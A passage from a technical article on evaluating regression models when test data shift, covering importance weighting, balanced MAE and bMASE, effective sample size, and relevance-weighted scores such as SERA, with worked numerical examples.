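No useful metric can meet this definition exactly on finite data, because even two random samples from the same source give different averages. If errors are normally distributed with a variance of 1, the MSE of 100 cases typically differs from its expected value by $\sqrt{2/100}\approx 0.14$. The equality can hold only in expectation, or in the limit of very large test sets. Meeting the definition also doesn't make a metric good, since a metric that gave every model a score of 7 would meet it.

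### What stays the same when the data change

Whether a correction can make a metric invariant depends on which part of the model's error stays constant. Under covariate shift, the relation from inputs to target is constant, so the average error for any given input is too. Under target shift, the distribution of inputs at each target value is constant, so the conditional error at each target value is. With $L$ for the error measure, the overall average is

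$$\mathbb{E}[L]=\int \mathbb{E}[L\mid X=x]\,p(x)\,dx=\int \mathbb{E}[L\mid Y=y]\,p(y)\,dy$$

In covariate shift, correcting for changes in $p(x)$ is enough to make two datasets comparable. In target shift, it is enough to correct for changes in $p(y)$. Using the wrong correction can leave a difference, as in this example of a temperature forecast:

| Weather today | Possible temperatures tomorrow | Forecast | Absolute error |
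| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settled | 30 or 32 °C, equally likely | 31 °C | 1 °C |
| Unsettled | 22 or 30 °C, equally likely | 26 °C | 4 °C |

If settled and unsettled days are equally common, half of the 30 °C days follow settled weather, and the conditional error at 30 °C is 2.5 °C. In a region where settled days are nine times as common, it is 1.3 °C, although the model and the weather's behaviour are the same. Weighting the three possible temperatures equally gives a score of 2.5 °C in the first region and 2.1 °C in the second, whereas weighting settled and unsettled days equally gives 2.5 °C in both.

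The opposite happens under target shift. On the road with the undetected slope, the car accelerates at either 0.8 or 1.2 m/s² with the same sensor readings. If both accelerations are equally common, a model that outputs 1.2 for those readings has an average error of 0.2 m/s². If 1.2 becomes three times as common as 0.8, the average error falls to 0.1 m/s², but the error is still 0.4 when the true acceleration is 0.8 and 0 when it is 1.2.

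De Lange and colleagues selected people by age, which produces target shift because the number of 70-year-olds in a study does not affect what their scans look like. Krell and Wehbe instead changed how often each input occurred. They trained a model on each of three functions, $2x$, $x|x|$ and $10\cos^2 x$, with a little noise. Of the training inputs, 300 were spread evenly between −4 and 4, and 700 were clustered near −3. They made seven test sets by moving the cluster from −3 to 3 in steps of 1.

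All the ordinary metrics changed as the cluster moved. Weighting by the density of the target values worked well for $2x$ and $10\cos^2 x$, but for $x|x|$ the MSE and MAE still changed when the cluster was at 0. Weighting by the density of the inputs kept the scores nearly constant for all three functions. This advantage is expected under covariate shift, but it was easy to obtain here because there was only one input. Krell and Wehbe warn that modelling the density of many inputs may be too slow or inaccurate, and they recommend weighting by target values in that case.

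Neither correction is enough if the relation between inputs and target changes. Jirsaraie, Kaufmann and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the generalizability of brain age models*, applied existing brain-age models to three groups of people aged 8 to 22. One model, a neural network, had an MAE of 4.0 years on the group scanned with an older type of scanner, but 22.9 and 21.7 years on the two groups scanned with a newer type. Jirsaraie and colleagues suspect that differences between scanners caused this. If they are right, the model can have very different errors for two people of the same age depending on the scanner, and weighting by age will not remove that difference.

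They retrained the network on young people, including some scanned with the newer machine, and its MAE in the last two groups fell to 1.2 and 1.8 years. The predictions were much more informative in the group with the higher MAE, where ages had a standard deviation of 4.1 years. In the other group the standard deviation was only 1.5 years, so always predicting the average age would also give an MAE of about 1.2 years if the ages follow a bell curve.

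### Missing target values

When the conditional errors are the same in both datasets, weighting the examples can convert a score on one dataset to a score on the other. Model A's MSE of 1.24 on a test set with 1% hot days becomes 5.80 if each hot day gets a weight of $0.20/0.01=20$ and each ordinary day a weight of $0.80/0.99\approx 0.81$, which matches its MSE on the dataset with 20% hot days.

Reweighting works only if the test set contains hot days. A random sample of 100 days from a climate where 1% of days are hot has a 37% chance of containing none. Model A's MSE is then 1.00, and reweighting can't account for its 5 °C errors on hot days because the sample has no hot days to weight. For the same reason, a test set of people aged 65 to 82 can't show how well a model estimates the ages of 50-year-olds. Filling such a gap requires new data or an assumption about how the errors continue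 outside the observed range.

### An experiment with four artificial models

Puetz and colleagues measured how much seven metrics change when only the test set's target distribution does. Their four artificial models, already mentioned, have errors whose size follows a formula. In the formulas, $d$ is the distance of the true value from the training mean, scaled so that $d=1$ corresponds to 40% of the target range:

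| Model | Size of error | At $d=0$ | At $d=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor in the tails | $0.5+10d^2$ | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Mediocre everywhere | $2.5+0.3d^2$ | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Good everywhere | $1.0+0.3d^2$ | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Good only in the tails | $0.5+10e^{-3d}$ | 10.5 | 1.0 |

Puetz and colleagues changed the test set from an even spread to a peaked one, as described earlier, using three families of distributions: the Gaussian, the Laplace, which has heavier tails, and the Weibull, which was lopsided, with a long tail on the right. For each model and metric, they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the size of their mean. The table gives the highest value among the four models, and the number of different orders in which the metric ranked them:

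| Metric | Gaussian | Laplace | Weibull | Different rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAE | 0.285 | 0.305 | 0.379 | 3 |
| MSE | 0.424 | 0.408 | 0.506 | 2 |
| R² | 0.058 | 0.087 | 0.078 | 2 |
| Geometric mean of absolute errors | 0.293 | 0.343 | 0.363 | 3–4 |
| SERA | 0.452 | 0.425 | 0.515 | 2 |
| Balanced MAE | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Scaled balanced MAE | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 1 |

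SERA is a sum of squared errors that gives more weight to target values marked as relevant. Puetz and colleagues say SERA is unstable because it is a sum rather than an average, so it grows with the number of relevant cases. The scaled balanced MAE is the balanced MAE divided by the balanced MAE of a constant prediction.

The MAE of the model that is mediocre everywhere had a coefficient of variation of at most 0.026, because changing where the test cases fall makes little difference when the errors are nearly the same across the range. The MAE of the model that is poor in the tails varied at least ten times as much.

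The much lower coefficient of variation for R² in this table overstates how stable it is compared with the MSE. If R² falls from 0.99 to 0.95, it changes by only 4%, but the share of variance that the model fails to explain becomes five times as large. R² also produced as many different rankings as the MSE, because the two metrics always rank models in the same order on any single test set.

The balanced metrics gave near-perfect results because of how the experiment was designed. Every error depends only on the true value, so the conditional errors cannot change between test sets, and a metric that gives equal weight to equal parts of the range hardly varies. Puetz and colleagues also spread at least 5% of the test values evenly so that no part of the range would be empty. The experiment is good evidence against comparing ordinary averages between datasets, because those averages failed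 even in this simple setting. It is much weaker evidence that balanced metrics would be stable on real data, where the same target value can come with easier inputs in one dataset than in another, as on the 30 °C days after settled weather.

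## Weighting errors so that every part of the target range counts equally

With *importance weighting*, anyone who has a model's individual errors can recalculate its average error as if the test set had a different target distribution. Each case's weight is the desired density at its target value divided by the actual density there.

### Desired density over actual density

Let $p(y)$ be the density of target values in the test set, $q(y)$ the desired density and $e(y)$ the conditional error. Multiplying and dividing by $p(y)$ gives

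$$\int e(y)\,q(y)\,dy=\int e(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,p(y)\,dy$$

The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution, so the existing test cases can estimate it. With $L_i$ for the error of case $i$, the estimate is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{q(y_i)}{p(y_i)}$$

If every part of the range should count equally, $q$ is constant and cancels, which leaves the inverse-density weight $1/p(y_i)$. The car's test cases are 750 times as dense between 0 and 0.1 m/s² as between 2.0 and 2.5 m/s², so a case in the second interval gets 750 times the weight of a case in the first. The total weight of the two hard accelerations is five times that of the 300 gentle cases, because the second interval is five times as wide.

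The same calculation works for inputs. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) sets out Shimodaira's 2000 result that, under covariate shift, the squared error on the original data, weighted by the ratio of the input densities, has the same expected value as the unweighted squared error on the new data. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a form of cross-validation that uses such weights to choose between models. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) points out that the method requires the original data to cover every input that occurs in the new data. The method's guarantees for finite samples also require the squared weights to have a finite average, a condition that often fails in practice.

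### Krell and Wehbe's procedure

In 2020, Krell and Wehbe proposed a way to apply inverse-density weights to any of the usual regression metrics:

1. Estimate the density of the true target values in the test set. A kernel density estimate adds up small bell curves, $K$, centred on the $n$ values: $\hat{p}(y)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{j}K\!\left(\frac{y-y_j}{h}\right)$.
2. Choose the width of the bell curves, the *bandwidth* $h$, by cross-validation, which checks density estimates against values left out of them.
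3. Give each case the weight $w_i=1/\hat{p}(y_i)$.
4. Replace every average in the metric's formula with a weighted average.

Weighting by inputs means estimating the density of the inputs in step 1 instead. Krell and Wehbe advise against using the predictions for this step because a model could then influence its own weights. They also allow a desired density that isn't flat, for example to avoid giving very high weights to noisy values at the edge of the range.

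Cross-validation took about a second for 1,000 cases, compared with 0.02 seconds for two common rules of thumb, but the rules sometimes gave much worse density estimates. Even the cross-validated estimate was sometimes poor with 100 cases, but 200 were enough for all the distributions tested.

*Integral approximation by kernel smoothing* (2014) proves that dividing by an estimated density can be more accurate than dividing by the true one. Where a sample happens to contain too many cases, the estimated density is also too high, so dividing by it partly cancels the excess. The theorem concerns averages of a fixed function of the sampled values, so it covers chance variation in where the test cases fall but not variation in error among cases with the same target value.

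That proof uses a density estimated at each case from the other cases only. Krell and Wehbe include the case itself, which limits how much weight an isolated case can get. The case's own bell curve makes the estimated density there at least $0.4/(nh)$, so the case counts for a stretch of the target range at most about 2.5 bandwidths wide.

### The weighted MSE and R²

The weighted versions of the MSE and R² are

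$$\text{MSE}_w=\frac{\sum_i w_i(\hat{y}_i-y_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad R^2_w=1-\frac{\sum_i w_i(\hat{y}_i-y_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i(\bar{y}-y_i)^2}$$

Krell and Wehbe keep the unweighted mean $\bar{y}$ in the denominator of $R^2_w$. The weighted mean is the constant prediction with the lowest weighted squared error, so predicting it for every sample can score above zero.

In the five-case acceleration table, giving the hard acceleration a weight of 4 and each gentle case a weight of 1 makes the two kinds of driving count equally. This weighting raises the MSE from 0.204 to 0.50 and the mean acceleration from 0.6 to 1.275 m/s². If the denominator of $R^2_w$ still uses the ordinary mean, a model that always predicts 1.275 scores 0.26, although it ignores its inputs. Using the weighted mean instead lowers that score to 0 and the original model's score from 0.71 to 0.60.

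### Experiments with a moving peak

In their tests with a moving peak of inputs, Krell and Wehbe used support vector regression, which fits a smooth curve and ignores errors below a chosen tolerance, here 0.1. The noise in the target values was between 0 and 0.1. Input weights kept the scores nearly constant, while target weights failed for $x|x|$ when the peak was at 0.

The experiment changed the distribution of inputs, and input weights correct for exactly that change. Target weights are guaranteed to work only if each target value keeps the same mix of inputs. For $10\cos^2 x$, several inputs give the same target value, and their proportions change as the peak moves. Target weights probably worked for this function because the model had similar errors at those inputs.

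For $x|x|$, each target value comes from essentially one input, so target weights could have worked if the density estimate had been accurate. The function is flat at 0, so inputs near 0 all have nearly the same target value. The target values in the peak have a standard deviation of about 0.6 when the peak is at −3, but only about 0.03 when it is at 0. A single bandwidth can hardly suit both this narrow spike and the remaining values, which are scattered between −16 and 16, and this is a likely reason for the failure. Krell and Wehbe similarly suspect the pile-up of target values around 0, which occurs even when the inputs are evenly spread.

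They also used data from an underwater vehicle, with a model that estimated the water's resistance to turning from the vehicle's turning speed. They sorted the cases by speed and divided them into five equal parts. Each of five test sets contained all the cases plus five extra copies of one part, which then made up 60% of the set. The ordinary metrics varied widely between these sets. Both kinds of weights reduced the variation about equally well, but small peaks remained when the repeated part was at either end of the range, where the density estimate could not follow the steep rise. New recordings would be a harder test, because the extra cases here were copies and the model's errors on them were the same in every set.

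Krell and Wehbe used only one input in each experiment. *Correcting sampling biases via importance reweighting for spatial modeling* (2023) tested input weights with two inputs, the coordinates of a place on an artificial map. For a simple linear function, the unweighted estimate of the model's error was off by 6.2% on average. Weighting reduced this to 1.9% with the true density and 2.0% with an estimated one. For a more irregular function, the corresponding figures were 3.4%, 1.5% and 2.3%, so using an estimated density reduced accuracy more for that function.

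### Balanced MAE

Dividing the target range into bins of equal width avoids fitting a smooth density. With $K$ bins, and $a_k$ for the mean absolute error of the $n_k$ test cases in bin $k$, the balanced MAE is

$$\text{balanced MAE}=\frac{a_1+a_2+\dots+a_K}{K}$$

Each case gets a weight proportional to $1/n_k$, so this is inverse-density weighting with a histogram as the density estimate. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression*, introduced the name for a test on estimating people's ages from photographs. They treat the score as the ordinary error on a hypothetical balanced test set. Treating the score this way assumes target shift.

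The choice of metric changed which of their models looked best. The table gives errors in years for ordinary training, for a model whose last layer they retrained with more weight on rare ages, and for their own method, a training loss that allows for the uneven distribution of ages:

| Training | MAE | Balanced MAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 8.06 | 13.92 |
| Last layer retrained with weights | **7.79** | 13.09 |
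| Ren and colleagues' loss | 8.12 | **12.66** |

Puetz and colleagues use the same metric with a fixed rule for the bins. The range runs from the lowest to the highest target value in the test set, and the Freedman–Diaconis rule sets the width:

$$\text{width}=\frac{2\times\text{IQR}}{n^{1/3}}$$

Here IQR is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the target values. For 1,000 cases from a bell curve, each bin is 0.27 standard deviations wide, which usually gives about 24 bins. A fixed rule stops researchers from choosing the bins that favour their own method. But this rule was designed for drawing histograms and doesn't account for how many cases each bin needs for a stable average error. In the bell curve example, the outermost bins often hold only one or two cases.

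In *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and Rauh (2025) warn that a small shift in the bin boundaries can then change a bin's error a lot.

Puetz and colleagues prefer absolute to squared errors because of these small bins. If errors are normally distributed around zero, the standard deviation of a single absolute error is 76% of its mean, compared with 141% for a squared error. Estimating a bin's MSE therefore takes 3.5 times as many cases as estimating its MAE with the same relative precision.

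They also tried a version without bins, which estimates the error at 500 evenly spaced target values from the cases near each one. The two versions differed by 1–5% on artificial test sets of at least 2,000 cases, but one of their nine real tasks, on tyre temperature, has only 280 test cases.

### Six methods and a baseline

Balanced MAE is in the units of the target, so it can't be averaged sensibly over tasks as different as predicting heart rate and air pollution. Puetz and colleagues therefore use the scaled version mentioned earlier, which they call the balanced mean absolute scaled error (bMASE). It divides the model's balanced MAE by that of a constant prediction, here the median of the training targets. bMASE is 0 for perfect predictions and 1 for the constant prediction.

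They used it to compare six methods for improving accuracy on rare values with an ordinary baseline, a neural network trained on absolute error. They trained each version ten times on each of the nine tasks and combined the tasks with a geometric mean:

| Method | Change to the baseline | bMASE | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UVote | Several outputs, combined using their estimated uncertainty | **0.173** | 0.166–0.182 |
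| LDS | More weight on rare values, using smoothed frequencies | 0.200 | 0.177–0.223 |
| SQInv | Weights of one over the square root of the frequency | 0.208 | 0.183–0.241 |
| Focal-L1 | Weights that depend on the size of the error | 0.214 | 0.194–0.233 |
| Baseline | None | 0.216 | 0.190–0.242 |
| ConR | Extra loss on the network's internal representation | 0.234 | 0.191–0.282 |
| RnC | Separate first stage that trains the internal representation | 0.331 | 0.253–0.407 |

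Four methods have a better average than the baseline, but only UVote's interval lies entirely below the baseline's. The best method also varies by task. On PM10, LDS reduced bMASE from 0.687 to 0.477 by giving up some accuracy at common concentrations, while UVote barely improved on the baseline.

More than half of UVote's overall advantage comes from Monterey, where it reduced bMASE from 0.251 to 0.085. Without that task, its geometric mean would be 11% below the baseline's instead of 20%. The baseline did unusually badly on Monterey, and its results there varied a lot between training runs. Puetz and colleagues also report results for the same network trained on squared error, with no correction for rare values. Its geometric mean over the nine tasks is 0.174, almost the same as UVote's. Changing the baseline's loss to squared error would apparently have achieved nearly all of UVote's average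 improvement.

### Effective sample size

Weighting each part of the target range equally makes a score depend heavily on a few cases, so the score varies more from one test set to another. If a test set has 950 common cases and 50 rare ones, and each group gets half of the total weight, then each common case has a weight of $0.5/950$ and each rare case $0.5/50$.

If the errors are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the weights add up to 1, the variance of the weighted average is $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2$. The plain average of $m$ cases has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*:

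$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1}{0.25/950+0.25/50}=190$$

The weighted score is only as precise as a plain average of 190 cases, so its standard error is 2.3 times that of a plain average of all 1,000. Survey statisticians use an equivalent formula by Leslie Kish, and *balance* (2023), a paper on a Python package for weighting survey data, proves it in the same way.

For balanced MAE, the effective sample size is $K^2/\sum_k(1/n_k)$. A bin with a single case adds 1 to the sum, so the effective sample size can't exceed $K^2$ however many cases the other bins contain. For 1,000 cases drawn from a bell curve and split into 24 bins with typical counts, the effective sample size is roughly 140.

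Widening the range that the weights cover sharply reduces the effective sample size. If target values follow a bell curve and inverse-density weights cover three standard deviations on either side of the mean, the effective sample size is about 20% of the number of cases. Extending the range to four standard deviations reduces it to about 1.6%.

In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) criticise the formula because it uses only the weights and ignores the quantity being averaged. If errors on rare cases in the example had three times the standard deviation of errors on common ones, the weighted score would be only as precise as one from a balanced test set of about 110 cases, not 190. The formula also never gives a value below 1, even if the true variance is infinite.

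Despite these flaws, it is a useful warning. *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (2026) reports the effective sample size and a 95% interval with each weighted score. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) also checks how concentrated the weights are. In its simulations, only weighted methods that also left out training sites near each test site consistently reduced the bias in the estimated RMSE. On nitrogen dioxide measurements from Germany, these methods gave the monitoring sites highly unequal weights.

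One compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses this for training, where a lower power corrects less of the shift but limits the variance. With a power of one half in the example, each rare case gets 4.4 times the weight of a common one instead of 19 times. The effective sample size rises to about 720, but the rare cases then supply only 19% of the weight, so the score no longer gives the two groups equal importance.

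### Empty bins and extreme cases

No weight can make up for a bin without test cases, and the formula for balanced MAE would divide by zero. Leaving the bin out means the score covers less of the target range. If a model has an error of 1 in nine bins and 10 in the tenth, its balanced MAE is 1.9, but it falls to 1.0 on a test set with no cases in the tenth bin.

Even wide bins can be empty. In *Density-based weighting for imbalanced regression*, Steininger, Kobs and colleagues (2021) divided each of 20 test sets into only five bins. Five of the sets had one empty bin, and two others had two.

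Defining the range by the lowest and highest test values also gives single cases a lot of influence. Suppose the car's test accelerations fill the range from −2.5 to 2.5 m/s², except for one value of 7.5 m/s² caused by a sensor fault. With bins 0.1 m/s² wide, the range has 100 bins, 49 of them empty. If the empty bins are left out, the faulty case supplies one of the 51 bin averages, so it gets about 2% of the weight.

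The version without bins instead fills the gap with the errors of the nearest cases, so the faulty case determines the estimated error from about 5.0 to 7.5 m/s², a quarter of the whole range. The close agreement between the two versions in the artificial experiment therefore doesn't carry over to test sets with large gaps.

Steininger and colleagues found a similar problem when they plotted errors against the rarity of the target value. They smoothed the curve by averaging over 300 cases at a time, but two cases still caused visible jumps. Nearly all the models made extremely large errors on them, probably because of an unusually high input value. If such a case were alone in its bin, its error would not be averaged with any others.

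### Differences between training runs

Neural networks give somewhat different predictions each time they are trained, because training involves random choices, such as the initial values of a network's internal numbers. A number called the *seed* determines these choices. Puetz and colleagues used ten seeds for each method and task and calculated how much the MAE in each bin varied across seeds.

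The mean absolute error (MAE) varied more in bins with fewer test cases. For the baseline, the rank correlation between the number of cases in a bin and the standard deviation of its MAE ranged from −0.57 to −0.95, depending on the task. The best method on each task had a similar or stronger correlation. On Monterey, UVote greatly reduced the average error, but its error still varied more in sparse bins.

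These correlations have more than one cause. Bins with few test cases usually have few training cases too, so the network's predictions there depend more on the random choices. Averaging over few test cases also removes less of the variation, even if every individual prediction varies equally. Errors in these bins tend to be larger as well, so they can differ more in absolute terms.

This instability carries over into the overall balanced MAE score. On PM10, the baseline's 95% interval was ±3% of the mean for MAE and ±7% for balanced MAE. Every seed used the same test set, so these intervals don't include the uncertainty from having only a few rare test cases. More training runs would narrow the intervals without reducing that uncertainty.

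### Comparing bMASE between datasets

The geometric mean makes bMASE suitable for comparing methods over a fixed collection of datasets. If two methods use the same test sets, the constant predictor's error cancels in the ratio of their scores, so their ranking would be the same with any other reference model. A 10% reduction in balanced error counts equally on every dataset, however large the error was initially. Someone who needs one task to work well may still prefer a method with a worse overall score.

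Comparing scores across datasets is harder. The baseline's bMASE is 0.023 on battery charge and 0.687 on PM10, so it removes about 98% of the constant predictor's balanced error on the first task and 31% on the second. This difference doesn't show that the battery model is better designed, because the inputs determine the battery's charge almost completely, while much of the variation in PM10 may be impossible to predict from the available measurements.

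The score also depends on the width of the target range. A model that is off by 1 everywhere has a bMASE of 0.4 on a range from 0 to 10 with a training median of 5, but 0.2 on a range from 0 to 20 with a training median of 10. Equal weighting removes the effect of how often each value occurs, but the constant predictor's error in the denominator still grows with the range, much as the variance does in R².

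A model can get a bMASE below 1 without learning anything from its inputs. bMASE divides by the error of always predicting the training median, which is the best constant for ordinary MAE, but the best constant for an evenly weighted range is the midpoint. Suppose the range is 0 to 1,000 and the training median is 100. Always predicting 100 gives a balanced MAE of 410, while always predicting 500 gives 250, and so a bMASE of 0.61. That is lower than the baseline's 0.687 on PM10, a task whose target values also have a long upper tail. Dividing by the error of the best constant instead would make 1 the lowest score a model could get without using its inputs.

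To compare one model on two datasets, researchers should use the same range, bins and constant for both. The constant predictor's error is then nearly the same on both datasets, so researchers can compare the balanced MAEs directly, in the target's own unit.

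## Relevance functions and separate scores for common and rare values

Giving every part of the target range equal weight is also a judgement about what matters, and users often have different priorities. An air-quality office, for example, needs accurate forecasts of dangerous pollution more than of clean air. A relevance function lets the user specify how much each target value matters, and this is then used to weight the errors. A simpler alternative is to report separate scores for common and rare values and let the reader decide how much weight to give each.

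### Setting a relevance function

A *relevance function*, $\phi$, gives each target value a number from 0 to 1 that states how much accuracy there matters. Nobody can set this number for every possible value, so Ribeiro and Moniz fix it at a few control points and draw a smooth curve through them. For nitrogen dioxide in Oslo, they take the control points from a European Union directive. Relevance is 0 up to 40 micrograms per cubic metre, the guideline for the annual mean, and 1 from 150, the limit for a single hour. Between two control points $y_0$ and $y_1$ with relevance 0 and 1, the curve is

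$$\phi(y)=3u^2-2u^3,\qquad u=\frac{y-y_0}{y_1-y_0}$$

The relevance function is flat at both ends and always stays between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary cubic spline can go outside that range. Ribeiro and Moniz apply the function to the logarithm of the concentration, so 100 micrograms has a relevance of 0.78.

Often no expert or directive is available, so Ribeiro and Moniz take the control points from a boxplot of the target values, assuming that extreme values matter most. The median gets relevance 0, and the ends of the whiskers, beyond which values count as outliers, get relevance 1. Ribeiro and Moniz use a boxplot that adjusts the whiskers for skewness, because the standard limit of 1.5 interquartile ranges beyond the middle half of the data labels too many values in a long tail as outliers. For the Oslo data, this gives a relevance of 0 at 46.9 micrograms and 1 at 116.3, fairly close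 to the directive. The relevance of 100 micrograms becomes 0.93.

That agreement was partly luck. Ribeiro and Moniz also compared automatic relevance functions with international guidelines for particle pollution (PM10) in Beijing, rural Germany and Oslo, and concluded that the two match only if the sample's median and whiskers lie near the guideline values. The method can also miss rare values because, as Wibbeke and colleagues point out, boxplot statistics suit only distributions with a single peak. If nearly half the target values are near 10, nearly half are near 30 and the few others are near 20, the median is about 20, and the rarest values get a relevance of 0.

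Even experts may not know at what target value relevance should begin. Costa and Moniz (2022), in *Robustness Evaluation of Regression Tasks with Skewed Domain Preferences*, give the example of blood tests for Alzheimer's disease, where researchers have not agreed which concentrations call for treatment. Costa and Moniz suggest scoring models under many similar relevance functions. Some shift the original curve along the target range, and others make its slope steeper or gentler. A model that scores best under nearly all of them is a safer choice than one that scores best only under the original curve.

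### The squared error-relevance area

Ribeiro and Moniz turn relevance into a score called the **squared error-relevance area** (SERA). For a cutoff $t$ between 0 and 1, add up the squared errors of all cases with a relevance of at least $t$. SERA is the area under the curve of these sums:

$$\text{SER}_t=\sum_{i:\,\phi(y_i)\ge t}(\hat{y}_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \text{SERA}=\int_0^1 \text{SER}_t\,dt$$

The integral has a simpler form. A case with a relevance of 0.57 belongs to the sum at every cutoff from 0 to 0.57 and at none above that, so it adds 0.57 times its squared error to the area. The same holds for every case:

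$$\text{SERA}=\sum_i \phi(y_i)\,(\hat{y}_i-y_i)^2$$

SERA is therefore a sum of squared errors weighted by relevance. Wibbeke and colleagues note that this makes it equivalent to DenseLoss with squared errors if both use the same relevance function. In *Model Optimization in Imbalanced Regression*, Silva, Ribeiro and Moniz (2022) derive the slope of SERA for each prediction, $2\phi(y_i)(\hat{y}_i-y_i)$, which a training algorithm needs to minimise SERA. They trained two common tree-based algorithms to minimise SERA on 36 datasets and found them better at predicting extreme values than the same algorithms trained on squared error.

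SERA needs no relevance threshold, but a case with a relevance of exactly 0 contributes nothing to it, so Ribeiro and Moniz are only partly right that it takes account of ordinary cases. With the directive's control points, a model could make very large errors in every hour below 40 micrograms without changing its SERA.

### Two models with the same MSE

*Resampling strategies for imbalanced regression* illustrates SERA with ten cases from a dataset on fuel consumption and two invented models:

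| Target value | Relevance | Error of model 1 | Error of model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.70 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.80 |
| 3.20 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.50 |
| 3.50 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 4.10 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 4.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4.70 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 5.20 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| 5.70 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| 9.20 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.06 |
| 17.30 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.04 |

The two models make the same ten errors in opposite order, so both have an MSE of about 0.955. Weighting by relevance separates them:

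$$\text{SERA}_1=0.02\times0.81+0.57\times1.21+1.69+2.25+3.24\approx 7.89$$
$$\text{SERA}_2=0.02\times0.25+0.57\times0.09+0.01+0.0036+0.0016\approx 0.07$$

The survey reports 7.885 and 0.076. The small difference for model 2 probably arises because the usual software approximates the integral in steps of 0.001.

The large gap depends on treating low values as unimportant, although 2.70 is the lowest value in the dataset and as rare as the high ones. If the three lowest target values also had a relevance of 1, the scores would be 7.90 and 7.25.

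Ribeiro and Moniz trained 30 models on each of 34 datasets and picked the best by MSE and by SERA. The choices matched on 22 datasets and differed on 12. On average, the models chosen by SERA had lower errors than those chosen by MSE on cases with a relevance above about 0.1, and slightly higher errors elsewhere. Some of that advantage is automatic because they used the same test cases to choose the models and to compare them.

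### Relevance does not cancel frequency

A group's weight in SERA is its relevance times its number of cases, so common values can still dominate. Take the two temperature models from earlier: model A has squared errors of 1 on ordinary days and 25 on hot days, and model B has 2.5 and 4. Let hot days have a relevance of 1 and ordinary days a relevance of $r$. If $q$ is the share of hot days, the two models have the same SERA when

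$$r=\frac{14q}{1-q}$$

and model B is better when $r$ is smaller than this. With 5% hot days the threshold is 0.74, so nobody needs to know $r$ precisely to prefer model B. With 2% hot days it falls to 0.29, and someone who set $r$ at 0.5 would choose B on the first test set and A on the second.

This also makes SERA unsuitable for comparing datasets. Because it is a sum, an obvious remedy is to divide it by the total relevance of the cases. Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025), in *Intersectional Divergence*, do something similar when they compare a model's errors between groups of people: they divide the sum of squared errors at each cutoff by the number of cases that remain. Either division removes the effect of the test set's size but leaves the effect of its target distribution. The table gives model A's scores on two test sets of 1,000 days, with a relevance of 0.1 for ordinary days:

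| Score of model A | 1% hot days | 20% hot days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSE | 1.24 | 5.80 |
| SERA | 349 | 5,080 |
| SERA ÷ total relevance | 3.2 | 18.1 |
| Average with weights of relevance ÷ share of days | 22.8 | 22.8 |

The score divided by total relevance changes even more than the MSE does. The last row stays constant because it divides each day's relevance by how common that kind of day is. This is importance weighting with a desired density proportional to relevance. Wibbeke and colleagues use the same ratio, desired density over actual density, as a relevance function to decide how many extra copies or variants of rare cases to add to the training data.

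Taking the relevance function from each dataset's own boxplot adds another difference between their scores. Suppose particle concentrations have a median of 20 and an upper whisker of 60 in a clean town, and a median of 90 and an upper whisker of 300 in a polluted city. A concentration of 120 has a relevance of 1 in the town and, if only high values matter, about 0.06 in the city. A forecast that is off by 10 at that concentration adds 100 to SERA in the town and less than 6 in the city. Dividing the scores afterwards cannot correct this, because they measure errors in different parts of the target range. To compare datasets, researchers have to use the same relevance function for all of them, for example one based on a health guideline.

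### Precision and recall for regression

In 2009 Luís Torgo and Rita Ribeiro adapted precision and recall to regression. A relevance threshold, $t_R$, takes the place of the positive class. Recall concerns the cases whose true value is relevant, and precision concerns those whose predicted value is. *Resampling strategies for imbalanced regression* gives the formulas as

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\sum_{\phi(y_i)>t_R}(1+U_i)}{\sum_{\phi(y_i)>t_R}(1+\phi(y_i))},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\sum_{\phi(\hat{y}_i)>t_R}(1+U_i)}{\sum_{\phi(\hat{y}_i)>t_R}(1+\phi(\hat{y}_i))}$$

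Here $U_i$ is the utility of a prediction, a benefit minus a cost. An exact prediction has a utility equal to the relevance of the true value. Utility falls as the error grows and can become negative. The penalty depends on the relevance of both the true and the predicted value. F1 combines precision and recall as in classification. In the fuel example, F1 is 0.598 for model 1 and 0.983 for model 2.

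These scores are harder to interpret than the standard scores with the same names. Suppose the penalty gives equal weight to the two relevances, and a model completely misses a case of relevance 1 by predicting a value of relevance 0. The utility is then −0.5, so the case adds 0.5 to the numerator of recall and 2 to the denominator. A model that missed every relevant case this way would have a recall of 0.25 instead of 0.

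The threshold determines which cases count. In the fuel example, a threshold of 0.5 bases recall on the four highest target values, and a threshold of 0.8 excludes the case at 5.20. Precision for model 1 is based on only two cases, because its predictions of 4.10 and 4.40 for true values of 5.20 and 5.70 have almost no relevance. Cases whose true and predicted values both have relevance below the threshold affect neither score, just as true negatives do not affect F1 in classification. Ribeiro and Moniz object that this can favour models that neglect the majority of cases, and Wibbeke and colleagues object that the threshold is subjective and splits a continuous range in two.

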